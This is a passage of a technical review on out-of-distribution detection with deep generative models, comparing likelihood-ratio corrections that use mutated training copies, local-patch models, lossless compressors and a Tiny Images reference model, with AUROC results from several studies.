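Researchers can fit the reference model to copies of the training images that are damaged just enough to destroy the objects while keeping the general look. The model then describes what the training images have in common with many others. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* after having trouble recognizing DNA fragments from unknown kinds of bacteria. The likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C, which is a poor indicator of which bacterium it came from.

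### How the background cancels

Ren and colleagues assume that every input $x$ has two components. The background, $x_B$, follows statistics common to a broad population, and the semantic component, $x_S$, contains patterns specific to the training data. In a picture of a shirt on black, the black area is background and the shirt is semantic. Each pixel belongs to one component, but which one is unobserved. If the components are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$.

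Let $p_\theta$ be the model trained on the original inputs and $p_{\theta_0}$ the reference model trained on the damaged copies. The likelihood ratio score splits into two terms:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

The background term vanishes if both models predict the background equally well. The semantic term is useful if $p_\theta$ is more sharply peaked than $p_{\theta_0}$, which is plausible because the damage obscures the semantic patterns in the reference model's training data. In an autoregressive model the score is a sum over pixels, so background pixels that both models predict equally well add almost nothing, and nobody has to label them.

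The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train an autoregressive model on the training set.
2. Copy the training inputs and select each value in the copies with probability $\mu$, the mutation rate. Replace each selected value with a random one, drawn uniformly from the 256 brightness levels or the four DNA letters.
3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the mutated copies. An optional penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$, helps to stop it from memorizing details.
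4. Subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's, and flag the input if the result is low.

Ren and colleagues report that mutation rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments. A randomly drawn replacement can match the original letter, so a rate of 0.2 changes only about 15% of the letters in a DNA sequence.

For a small example, take images of six pixels. An item of clothing covers four pixels and leaves two black, while a handwritten digit covers two and leaves four black. Suppose the two models need the following numbers of bits:

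| | Model of the originals | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Each black pixel | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Each clothing pixel | 3 | 5 |
| Each digit pixel | 5 | 5 |
| Whole clothing image | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| Whole digit image | 10.4 | 10.8 |

The digit needs fewer bits than the clothing under the first model, so raw likelihood wrongly ranks it as more typical of the training data. The likelihood ratio score, which is the second column minus the first, ranks them correctly, with 8.2 for the clothing and 0.4 for the digit. Mutating the training images kept the reference model from learning the texture of fabric, so it encodes clothing less well than the first model does, while both models encode pen strokes about equally poorly.

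Black pixels don't cancel completely. At a mutation rate of 0.1, even an ideal reference model can give a black pixel a probability of only about 0.9, which leaves 0.15 bits uncancelled. But nearly every pixel adds this same amount, and all images have the same number of pixels, so it hardly affects the ranking.

The independence assumption is harder to defend, because the black pixels around a shirt trace its outline, so the background contains a good deal of information about the object. Zhang and Wischik doubt that a model could learn to separate the two at all, and point out that the final score is an ordinary likelihood ratio with the mutated inputs standing in for OOD data. The score therefore doesn't need the assumption. On this reading, though, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees only the best detector of mutated clothing, which looks nothing like a handwritten digit. Whether the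 score also detects digits depends on how the two networks behave on images that neither was trained on.

### Results on images and genomes

Ren and colleagues first tested PixelCNN++ models of Fashion-MNIST on digits from MNIST. Over ten training runs, the raw likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.089. The likelihood ratio raised the mean to 0.973 with mutation alone and to 0.994 with both mutation and the weight penalty.

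They also found good evidence that black pixels had skewed the raw likelihood. An image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of zero-valued pixels, and the images with the highest likelihood were mostly sandals and the digit 1. When they mapped each pixel's contribution, they found that the likelihood came mostly from the background, while the ratio came mostly from the object.

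With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the mean AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931, or 0.930 with the weight penalty. The reported standard errors of 0.032 and 0.042 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.13 over ten runs, so the results must have varied considerably between training runs.

For the genomic test, Ren and colleagues split bacteria by date of discovery. They trained on ten genera known before 2011, chose settings using sixty discovered between 2011 and 2016, and ran the final test on sixty discovered later. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one letter at a time, and it took fragments of 250 letters. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. The ratio reached 0.732 with mutation alone and 0.755 with the weight penalty added, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of twenty classifiers trained on genus labels. The ratio was roughly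 independent of the share of G and C in a fragment.

Detection was easier for genera that were genetically further from the training data, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC. The AUROC was 0.904 for the genus *Moorea*, but only 0.535 for *Lelliottia* and 0.514 for *Leclercia*, the two closest to the training genera. The classifier ensemble scored 0.866 and 0.807 on those two, so the fragments evidently contained enough information to distinguish them from the training genera, but the ratio did not capture it. Close relatives probably share many of the patterns that mutation removes, which would give them ratios similar to those of the training genera.

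*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applies the method to text requests in dialogue systems. It replaces random words instead of pixels and uses a small LSTM as the reference model.

### Choosing the mutation rate

Too little mutation makes the reference model nearly a copy of the first model, so the ratio carries no information, and too much keeps it from learning the background. Ren and colleagues chose the settings that best detected a separate set of OOD data. They used NotMNIST letters for the Fashion-MNIST model, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-10 model, and the genera from 2011 to 2016 for the genomic model. Because these inputs were used to choose the settings, they also count as reference data.

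The choice mattered a great deal for Fashion-MNIST. In one run, the AUROC on NotMNIST varied as follows:

| Weight penalty λ | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 |

Six of the nine settings did worse than guessing. The best mutation rate was 0.3 in most runs, outside the range that Ren and colleagues recommend.

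Ren and colleagues also tried tuning without any real OOD data, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels mutated as simulated OOD inputs. This favoured a mutation rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 100, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. They conclude that the settings are easy to tune. But in the table, the same settings score only 0.414 on NotMNIST, which is worse than guessing, although its letters are in the same format as MNIST's digits. A high AUROC on MNIST alone is therefore weak evidence that the settings are right. Even rescaling the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and training for longer lowered the MNIST result to 0.936.

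The choice of settings mattered less for the genomic model. Most settings gave similar results, and tuning on simulated OOD fragments led to the same choice as tuning on real ones. The simulation used a mutation rate of 10% because bacteria of the same family have genomes that are about 90% identical on average. There is no comparable guide for how much to alter images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) lists the two settings and the additional training among the method's drawbacks.

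### Where the gain disappears

Other researchers have tested the method on more datasets and other kinds of model. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained PixelCNN++ with the original code and settings in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) used VAEs in *Likelihood Regret* and tried three mutation rates for each training set. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which shares two authors with the original paper, reports results for VAEs and Glow at a mutation rate of 0.15. The table labels this paper's results DoSE.

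| Trained on | OOD images | Model | Tested by | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.201 | 0.924 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | VAE | DoSE | 0.931 | 0.503 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 0.071 | 0.126 |
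| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.193 | 0.265 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | DoSE | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | PixelCNN++ | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.465 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | Bitterwolf and colleagues | 0.530 | 0.536 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.982 | 0.936 |
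| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Glow | DoSE | 0.990 | 0.819 |

The large gain on SVHN appears only in the original experiments. In other experiments, the ratio barely changes the reversal, and it makes detection worse for models trained on SVHN, where raw likelihood already worked.

Xiao and colleagues blame the structure of the VAE, whose short hidden code smooths out fine detail, so the two models differ less from pixel to pixel than two autoregressive models would. *Density of States Estimation* similarly suggests that VAEs may not separate background from content as autoregressive models can. Neither explanation covers the failure of PixelCNN++ with the original code. The result of 0.126 is far below the published mean, even given how much this method varies between runs, and Bitterwolf and colleagues do not identify the cause.

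The ratio does produce large gains for VAEs on some pairs of datasets. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 0.792 on MNIST and from 0.074 to 0.807 on Fashion-MNIST. The background explanation is most convincing for these two datasets, because their images show objects on plain black. The ratio improved detection little for house numbers and faces, which fill most of the frame.

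### The classifier that should have matched

Ren and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to tell original inputs from mutated ones, and used its confidence as the score. In theory, it should do exactly as well as the two generative models, because an ideal classifier outputs the probability that an input is an original. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this probability ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

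In practice the classifier scored 0.455 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, with a standard error of 0.105, and 0.508 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On genomes it reached 0.635, about the same as raw likelihood. A poor reference distribution can't explain the gap on images, since the generative models also learned from mutated copies. (The rates differed somewhat, because Ren and colleagues tuned the classifier's separately and tried none above 0.1.)

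The likely explanation is that the classifier's task is too easy. At a rate of 0.1, about 78 of an image's 784 pixels are random, and a few bright specks on a black background are enough to identify a mutated copy. A network that has learned to detect specks accepts a clean digit because it has none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022) describes this problem, known as the density chasm, for reference images with added noise. A classifier that can separate two distributions by noise level alone learns little about their ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a related weakness: classifiers trained on images with artificial foreign objects became overconfident where training data were scarce. A generative model can't rely on specks alone because it has to predict every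 pixel.

Mutated images were more useful to a classifier that also had to learn the types of clothing. Adding them as an extra class raised its AUROC on MNIST from 0.734 to 0.877. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier against mutated CIFAR-10 images, it scored 0.551 on SVHN, while their PixelCNN++ ratio scored 0.126. The two scores are equivalent in theory, so the large differences in both directions must come from how the networks extrapolate.

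### Restricting the model to local patches

Mutation disrupts the correlations between nearby pixels. A good reference model should probably capture these correlations, which photographs and images of house numbers share. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) therefore leaves the training images intact and limits how much of each image the reference model can use.

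Their local model is autoregressive, but it predicts the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ only from earlier pixels within a horizon $h$:

$$p_l(x) = \prod_{i,j} p\left(x_{ij} \mid x_{[i-h:i-1,\;j-h:j+h]},\; x_{[i,\;j-h:j-1]}\right)$$

With $h = 3$, the context consists of seven pixels in each of the three rows above and three pixels to the left, or 24 in all. Only the first layer combines information from different pixels in this patch. Later layers process each position separately, so the network uses no information from further away. Samples from the model have plausible texture but show no recognizable objects. At a mutation rate of 0.1, only about 8% of such contexts in a greyscale image would be free of mutated pixels.

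Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh compared this model with a full PixelCNN trained on the same images. The table gives average bits per dimension. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Trained on | Images scored | Full model | Local model | Local minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 | −0.04 |
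| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

The local model predicts SVHN house numbers as well as the full model does, so what the full model has learned about the wider layout of CIFAR-10 photographs does not help it predict SVHN. On CIFAR-10, that knowledge saves 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image. The last column gives the average likelihood ratio score in bits per dimension, which is clearly positive only for CIFAR-10.

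To interpret the score, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh write the full model as a product of the local model and a non-local one, $p_f(x) \propto p_l(x)\,p_{nl}(x)$. An image is then likely only if both its texture and its overall arrangement are plausible. The ratio $p_f/p_l$ is proportional to the non-local density. Unlike the split into background and content, this factorization doesn't require each pixel to belong to one component. It also assumes less than it seems to, because dividing one positive probability by another always yields some third factor. The claim that this factor is low for foreign images does need evidence.

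For the four pairs they tested, the evidence is strong:

| Trained on | OOD images | Full model's likelihood | Ratio to local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.361 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |

The CelebA result stands out because the mutated reference scored only 0.583 on that pair with PixelCNN++. The researchers left out CIFAR-100, saying it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so these results don't extend to near-OOD data.

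With a local model as the reference, one chooses the horizon instead of the mutation rate. As the horizon grows, the local model approaches the full one and the ratio becomes constant. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference between the average scores of clothing and digits shrinks from 0.35 bits per dimension at $h = 1$ to 0.12 at $h = 3$ and 0.09 at $h = 5$. The difference has the correct sign at all three horizons, which suggests that the method is less sensitive to the horizon than to the mutation rate, although the averages alone don't determine the AUROC.

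Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later tried to get the same effect from a classifier, without a generative model. They cut random patches from the training images, enlarged them to full size and used them, together with the original images, as the reference data. An enlarged patch roughly keeps the local appearance of the image but loses its overall arrangement. They also added the same noise to the training and reference images, so that the classifier couldn't tell them apart by noise level.

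With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this classifier scored 0.980 on SVHN. So a classifier can succeed with altered copies if the alteration is harder to spot than random specks. But it scored only 0.583 on CelebA, 0.547 on CIFAR-100 and 0.370 on LSUN. It may have done well on SVHN because enlarged patches are blurrier than the originals, and house numbers tend to be smooth too. The researchers suspect that the patches represent only some of the images with natural local features. Their results improved on most pairs when they replaced the patches with Tiny Images, a large collection of varied small pictures.

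## An image compressor as the reference

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses existing lossless image compressors, such as the one behind PNG files, as reference models. The score is an image's bits per dimension under the in-distribution model minus the size of its compressed file. This method needs no second network or additional images.

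### Simple images get high likelihoods

Serrà and colleagues started by noticing that, across twelve datasets, the likelihood seemed to fall as the images became more complex. As in the tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. Omniglot, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images have large black areas, came just below the single-colour images. Traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a set of varied photographs, came just above the noise.

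To test this, they took images of random noise, averaged the pixels within square blocks and filled each block with its average. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew from 1 pixel wide to 32, at which point the whole image is a single colour. But averaging also pulls every block towards mid-grey, so the standard deviation of the pixel values falls from about 74 brightness levels in the original noise to about 2 with the largest blocks. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of complexity from that of low variance, which Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed as the cause.

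In theory, an image's complexity could be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues took the length of the compressed file in bits, without its header, and divided it by the number of pixel values. Across the twelve datasets, this measure's correlation with the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 under models trained on CIFAR-10, and about −0.77 under models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Used alone to detect SVHN, compressed length had an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as Glow's 0.083.

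*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that the preference for simple inputs also appears among the test images of a single dataset. Even after training on one complex CIFAR-10 photograph, Glow and iGPT, an autoregressive model, each assigned higher likelihoods to many unseen simple images than to that photograph. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found the same bias in recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods.

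### Turning a file length into a probability

Suppose that no compressed file is the beginning of another, so the decompressor can always detect where a file ends. If its input is a sequence of random coin flips, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular file of $B$ bits is $2^{-B}$. The sequence can begin with only one file, so these chances add up to at most 1 over all images, and we can use $2^{-B}$ as the image's probability. An image with a 3-bit file has a probability of 1/8, and each additional bit halves it. If the total is below 1, dividing every probability by the total makes them add up to 1 without changing the ranking of the images.

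Conversely, arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses a model's probability $p(x)$ to compress $x$ into a file of about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. *Physics-Aware, Shannon-Optimal Compression via Arithmetic Coding for Distributional Fidelity* (2026) uses such file lengths to check whether new data still match the dataset a model was fitted to.

Let $d$ be the number of pixel values and $L(x)$ the compressed length in bits per dimension. The compressor then defines a reference distribution $p_0(x) = 2^{-d\,L(x)}$, and the score of Serrà and colleagues is

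$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x) = \frac{1}{d}\log_2\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}$$

This is the likelihood ratio score per dimension with its sign reversed, so high values indicate out-of-distribution inputs. A compressor needs no training images, but its design reflects assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

For example, take a smooth picture of a house number and a detailed photograph of a frog, both scored by a model trained on photographs. The numbers are invented and in bits per dimension:

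| | Model | Compressed file | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number (smooth) | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Frog (detailed) | 3.4 | 5.2 | −1.8 |

The house number gets a higher raw likelihood than the frog because the model needs fewer bits to encode it. But the house number is also easy to compress. The model uses 1.8 fewer bits per value than the compressor on the frog and only 0.6 fewer on the house number, so the score correctly ranks the house number as further out of distribution.

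Serrà and colleagues suggest that users could also set the threshold at zero, because a positive score means that the compressor predicts the image better than the model does. In the example, this rule would accept both images. A good neural network may well predict even out-of-distribution images better than an old format such as PNG does, which would put their scores below zero. The experiments tested only how the score ranks images.

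### Results with three compressors

Serrà and colleagues tested Glow and PixelCNN++ with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, the newest of the three formats. The table gives AUROC values for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Raw likelihood | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
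| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

The correction improves every pair in the table. It also raises the AUROC on single-colour images, Omniglot, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST from below 0.03 to more than 0.99 with all three compressors. The gains are smaller for PixelCNN++. With FLIF, its AUROC reaches 0.929 on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 it rises only from 0.526 with raw likelihood to 0.535, and on Tiny ImageNet it falls from 0.642 to 0.589.

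Serrà and colleagues conclude that better compressors give slightly better results, but the best compressor varies between dataset pairs. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. Someone still has to choose the compressor, although they describe the score as parameter-free, and choosing it by its AUROC would make the OOD images reference data. They also tried a safer rule, which is to use whichever compressor gives the shortest file for each image, and this was almost always FLIF.

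They also report that larger models detect out-of-distribution data better. According to the caption, doubling the number of steps in each block of Glow raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.783 to 0.950 with a PNG compressor. But 0.950 is the larger model's result with FLIF, and its result with PNG is 0.787. The PNG results for the other datasets are also nearly the same for both sizes, so the apparent gain probably comes from a change of compressor.

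### Tests on held-out images

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, object that these AUROC values compare foreign images with the model's own training images. Models tend to give their training images higher likelihoods than new images from the same source, which makes any new image look more foreign. As a control in the original paper, Serrà and colleagues treated CIFAR-10's own test images as OOD. Without this effect, the AUROC should have been 0.5, but Glow with FLIF scored 0.618, so part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 must come from the higher likelihoods of the training images.

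Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the PNG correction themselves and included models trained on SVHN, which the original paper left out. The AUROC values are averages over three training runs.

| Trained on | OOD images | Glow, raw | Glow, PNG | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.126 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.571 |
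| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.748 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.137 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.491 | 0.442 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.717 | 0.827 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 0.979 | 0.768 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 0.974 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.981 |
| Mean | | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.632 | 0.763 |

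The correction still repairs most of the reversal on SVHN. With PNG and Glow, the result of 0.754 is not far below the original 0.787, so the use of training images explains little of the gap to the published 0.950. The choice of compressor explains more. The objection matters more for near-OOD data, where the PNG result for CIFAR-100 drops from 0.683 to 0.573. The comparison is only approximate, because Schirrmeister and colleagues started from networks already trained on a large general image collection. (References trained on that collection did better on average than PNG when they used the same architecture as the in-distribution model.)

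For models trained on SVHN, the correction makes detection worse on all three OOD datasets. Xiao and colleagues used the same Glow architecture as the original paper and found even weaker results, with corrected scores of only 0.518 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.633 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. Bomatter and colleagues tried the PNG correction on their continuous flows, and their own method, SITN, did better in every comparison.

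### How the correction can remove a good signal

The two invented images also show how the harm arises. Suppose a model trained on house numbers gives the house number 1.8 bits per dimension and the frog 4.0. Raw likelihood ranks them correctly, with a gap of 2.2 bits per dimension. But the frog's compressed file is 2.6 bits per dimension longer than the house number's. Subtracting the file lengths leaves −0.8 for the house number and −1.2 for the frog, so the frog now looks more familiar.

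In general, the difference between the scores of a foreign and a familiar image is

$$S(x_{out}) - S(x_{in}) = \Delta_{model} - \Delta_{file}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits per dimension that the foreign image needs. If the foreign image is simpler than the training images, $\Delta_{file}$ is negative and subtracting it helps. If the foreign image is more complex, $\Delta_{file}$ is positive and cancels some of the evidence that the model provides, or all of it. The ranking stays correct only if the foreign image costs the model more extra bits than it costs the compressor.

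If a compressor encoded the shared features of images exactly as the model does, subtracting its file length would cancel only those features. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the poor results for SVHN-trained models to differences in how Glow and PNG encode these features. In the example, the two images differ more in file length than in bits under either model, so subtracting the full file length overcorrects.

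Giving the compressed length less weight could help. Multiplying it by any number between about 0.54 and 0.85 would rank the two invented images correctly under both models. But the right weight depends on the model and the compressor, and finding it requires data. A similar choice arises in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026), which corrects a test for memorized training images by dividing the test statistic by a power of the compressed length. It uses JPEG because an exponent of 1 then works for every dataset.

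### Diffusion models

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) applied the complexity score to diffusion model likelihoods. The table compares its AUROC values with the Glow results from Schirrmeister and colleagues.

| Trained on | OOD images | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | Diffusion, raw | Diffusion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
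| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 0.990 | 0.080 |
| Sum | | 1.071 | 1.498 | 1.081 | 1.001 |

The sum of the two AUROC values helps show how much a score depends on the training data. If a detector ignored the training data and always called the smoother image foreign, the two values would add up to exactly 1, because every pair of images it ordered correctly in one direction would be wrong in the other. For Glow, the correction raises the sum from 1.071 to 1.498, so it reveals information about the training data that complexity had hidden. For the diffusion models, it removes nearly all such information. The corrected values also add up to 1.000 for SVHN and CelebA and to 1.001 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so compressed length must have determined these rankings almost alone. Over all twelve pairs that Heng and colleagues tested, the correction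 lowered the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.451.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.576 for the complexity score and 0.584 for uncorrected diffusion likelihood, on a different set of twelve pairs. The same figures appear in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), so they are not an independent replication. The correction changed no pair's AUROC by more than 0.020, whereas Heng and colleagues saw changes of up to 0.97. The compression term probably had very little weight in the later calculation. If so, the average is a poor guide to how well the correction works.

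## A large general image collection as the reference

Researchers can also train the reference model on a large and varied collection of photographs. Schirrmeister and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images (Tiny Images), which contains 79,302,017 pictures from the web, according to *ATOM* (2020). The pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10's. A model of this collection should learn what photographs have in common, so subtracting its log-likelihood from the main model's should leave what is specific to the main model's training data.

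### What photographs have in common

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, and compared how the models ranked the same images by likelihood. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.96 for every pair of models. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a Glow trained on the house numbers in SVHN and a Glow trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are almost the same detector. Both give house numbers the higher likelihood, which is correct only for the model trained on them.

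Much simpler models produce nearly the same ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far each pixel differed from the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference was, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. The total isn't a proper likelihood, but its correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83. They also trained a small Glow to score each of an image's sixteen 8 × 8 pixel patches separately. The sum of these scores had a correlation above 0.95 with the full model's likelihood, although the small model had no information about how the patches fit together.

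They then tested directly whether the object in an image affects its likelihood. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another and converted the result back into an image. The visible object mostly comes from the image that supplied the phases, but it had little effect on the likelihood. The mixed image's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

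The network's architecture is part of the reason. Glow normally uses convolutional layers, which combine nearby pixels the same way across the image. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers, which treat the image as one long list of numbers, and trained the new network on Fashion-MNIST. It predicted clothing images much less well, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its raw likelihood detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional Glow. The correlation between models trained on the two datasets fell from 0.85 to −0.2. The fully connected network was also shallower, with 8 steps per scale instead of 32, so the type of layer was not the only change.

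A NeurIPS reviewer of Schirrmeister and colleagues' paper objected that a rank correlation shows only that two quantities rise together, not that one dominates the other. The criticism is fair, but the likelihoods support the same conclusion. The Glow trained on Tiny Images encoded CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.41 bits per dimension, and a Glow trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 encoded them at 3.40, a difference of only about 30 bits per image. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that it made little difference whether Tiny Images included the CIFAR photographs.

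### The ratio to a model of Tiny Images

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the reference model on one million randomly chosen images from the Tiny Images dataset. The in-distribution model has the same architecture. To save time, they started it from the reference model's parameters and fine-tuned it on the in-distribution images. The score is the usual likelihood ratio between the two models.

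A rough calculation shows how this can correct the reversal. The Tiny Images model encodes CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.41 bits per dimension and house numbers at 2.34. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it encodes the photographs at 3.36. For house numbers, the calculation uses 2.39, from the CIFAR-10 Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues, a somewhat different network. Subtracting the CIFAR-10 figures from the Tiny Images figures gives likelihood ratio scores of about 0.05 for the photographs and −0.05 for the house numbers. The photographs now score slightly higher, as they should, whereas likelihood alone favoured the house numbers by about one bit per dimension.

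The table gives average AUROC values over three training runs. Each ratio uses a reference model with the same architecture as the in-distribution model.

| Trained on | OOD images | Glow, raw | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.126 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.748 | 0.929 |
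| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.874 | 0.137 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.528 | 0.491 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.663 | 0.810 | 0.717 | 0.876 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Mean | | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.632 | 0.870 |

The ratio improves detection for every pair in the table, including those with SVHN as the training data, where the PNG correction made detection worse. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the result is about the same as the 0.930 Ren and colleagues reported using mutated copies. A model of Tiny Images doesn't require a mutation rate, and the same reference model works for any in-distribution dataset of ordinary photographs.

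Near-OOD data remain difficult. With Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is only 0.668, and the opposite direction is barely better than guessing. One reason is that the signal is small. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 saves 0.05 bits per dimension (about 150 bits per image), compared with 0.28 (about 860 per image) for SVHN.

The reference data contain more information for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 than the two Glow models extract. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, and it reached 0.89 on CIFAR-100. The Glow ratio improved to 0.845 when they used Tiny Images as negative examples in training the in-distribution model.

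The ratio doesn't remove all influence of surface features either. Among 120,000 Tiny Images, the ones to which a CIFAR-10 Glow gave the highest raw likelihood were of a single colour. The ones with the highest ratio included some birds and planes, but most were still simple, and many were blue.

### Why the two models need the same architecture

Since Schirrmeister and colleagues trained both a Glow and a PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images, they could also pair each in-distribution model with the other kind of reference. These are the AUROC values with CIFAR-10 as the training data:

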